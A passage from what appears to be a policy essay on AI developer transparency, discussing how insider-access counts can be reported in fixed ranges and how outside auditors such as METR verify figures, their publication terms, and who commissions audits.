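The ranges should stay the same every time, or a developer could choose the ones that make its numbers look best. RAND's caps for level 3 suggest these ranges: up to 20 people, 21 to 50, 51 to 100, 101 to 250, and more than 250. At the example company, the standing count would move from the fourth range to the first when the engineers lost their permanent permissions, while the potential count would stay in the fourth. The public would therefore still see the main point of the before-and-after comparison without exact figures.

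However, ranges don't show changes within them. If the company cut its potential count from 205 to 105, it would remove almost half of the possible insiders but stay in the same range. The auditor can make up for this by confirming that the count fell and that the definition stayed the same.

An auditor who sees the underlying records can also correct a summary. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied on a survey of 16 employees and said that none of them believed Claude Opus 4.6 met a threshold for automating research. METR's reviewers learned from Anthropic, while preparing their *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. The correct number of answers was 15, which nobody could have worked out from the published total. METR expected Anthropic to revise its report.

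The arrangement works only if the auditor is free to report bad news. METR did that review under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have blocked publication entirely. Anthropic made no redactions and let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would eventually have noticed if nothing was published. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions, and the terms Anthropic announced in October 2026 for METR's team rule out a veto.

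Someone also has to commission the audit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it, according to thezvi. A developer that publishes only ranges should therefore name its auditor and the date of its next count in advance, so that the public will notice if the audit or the count doesn't happen.
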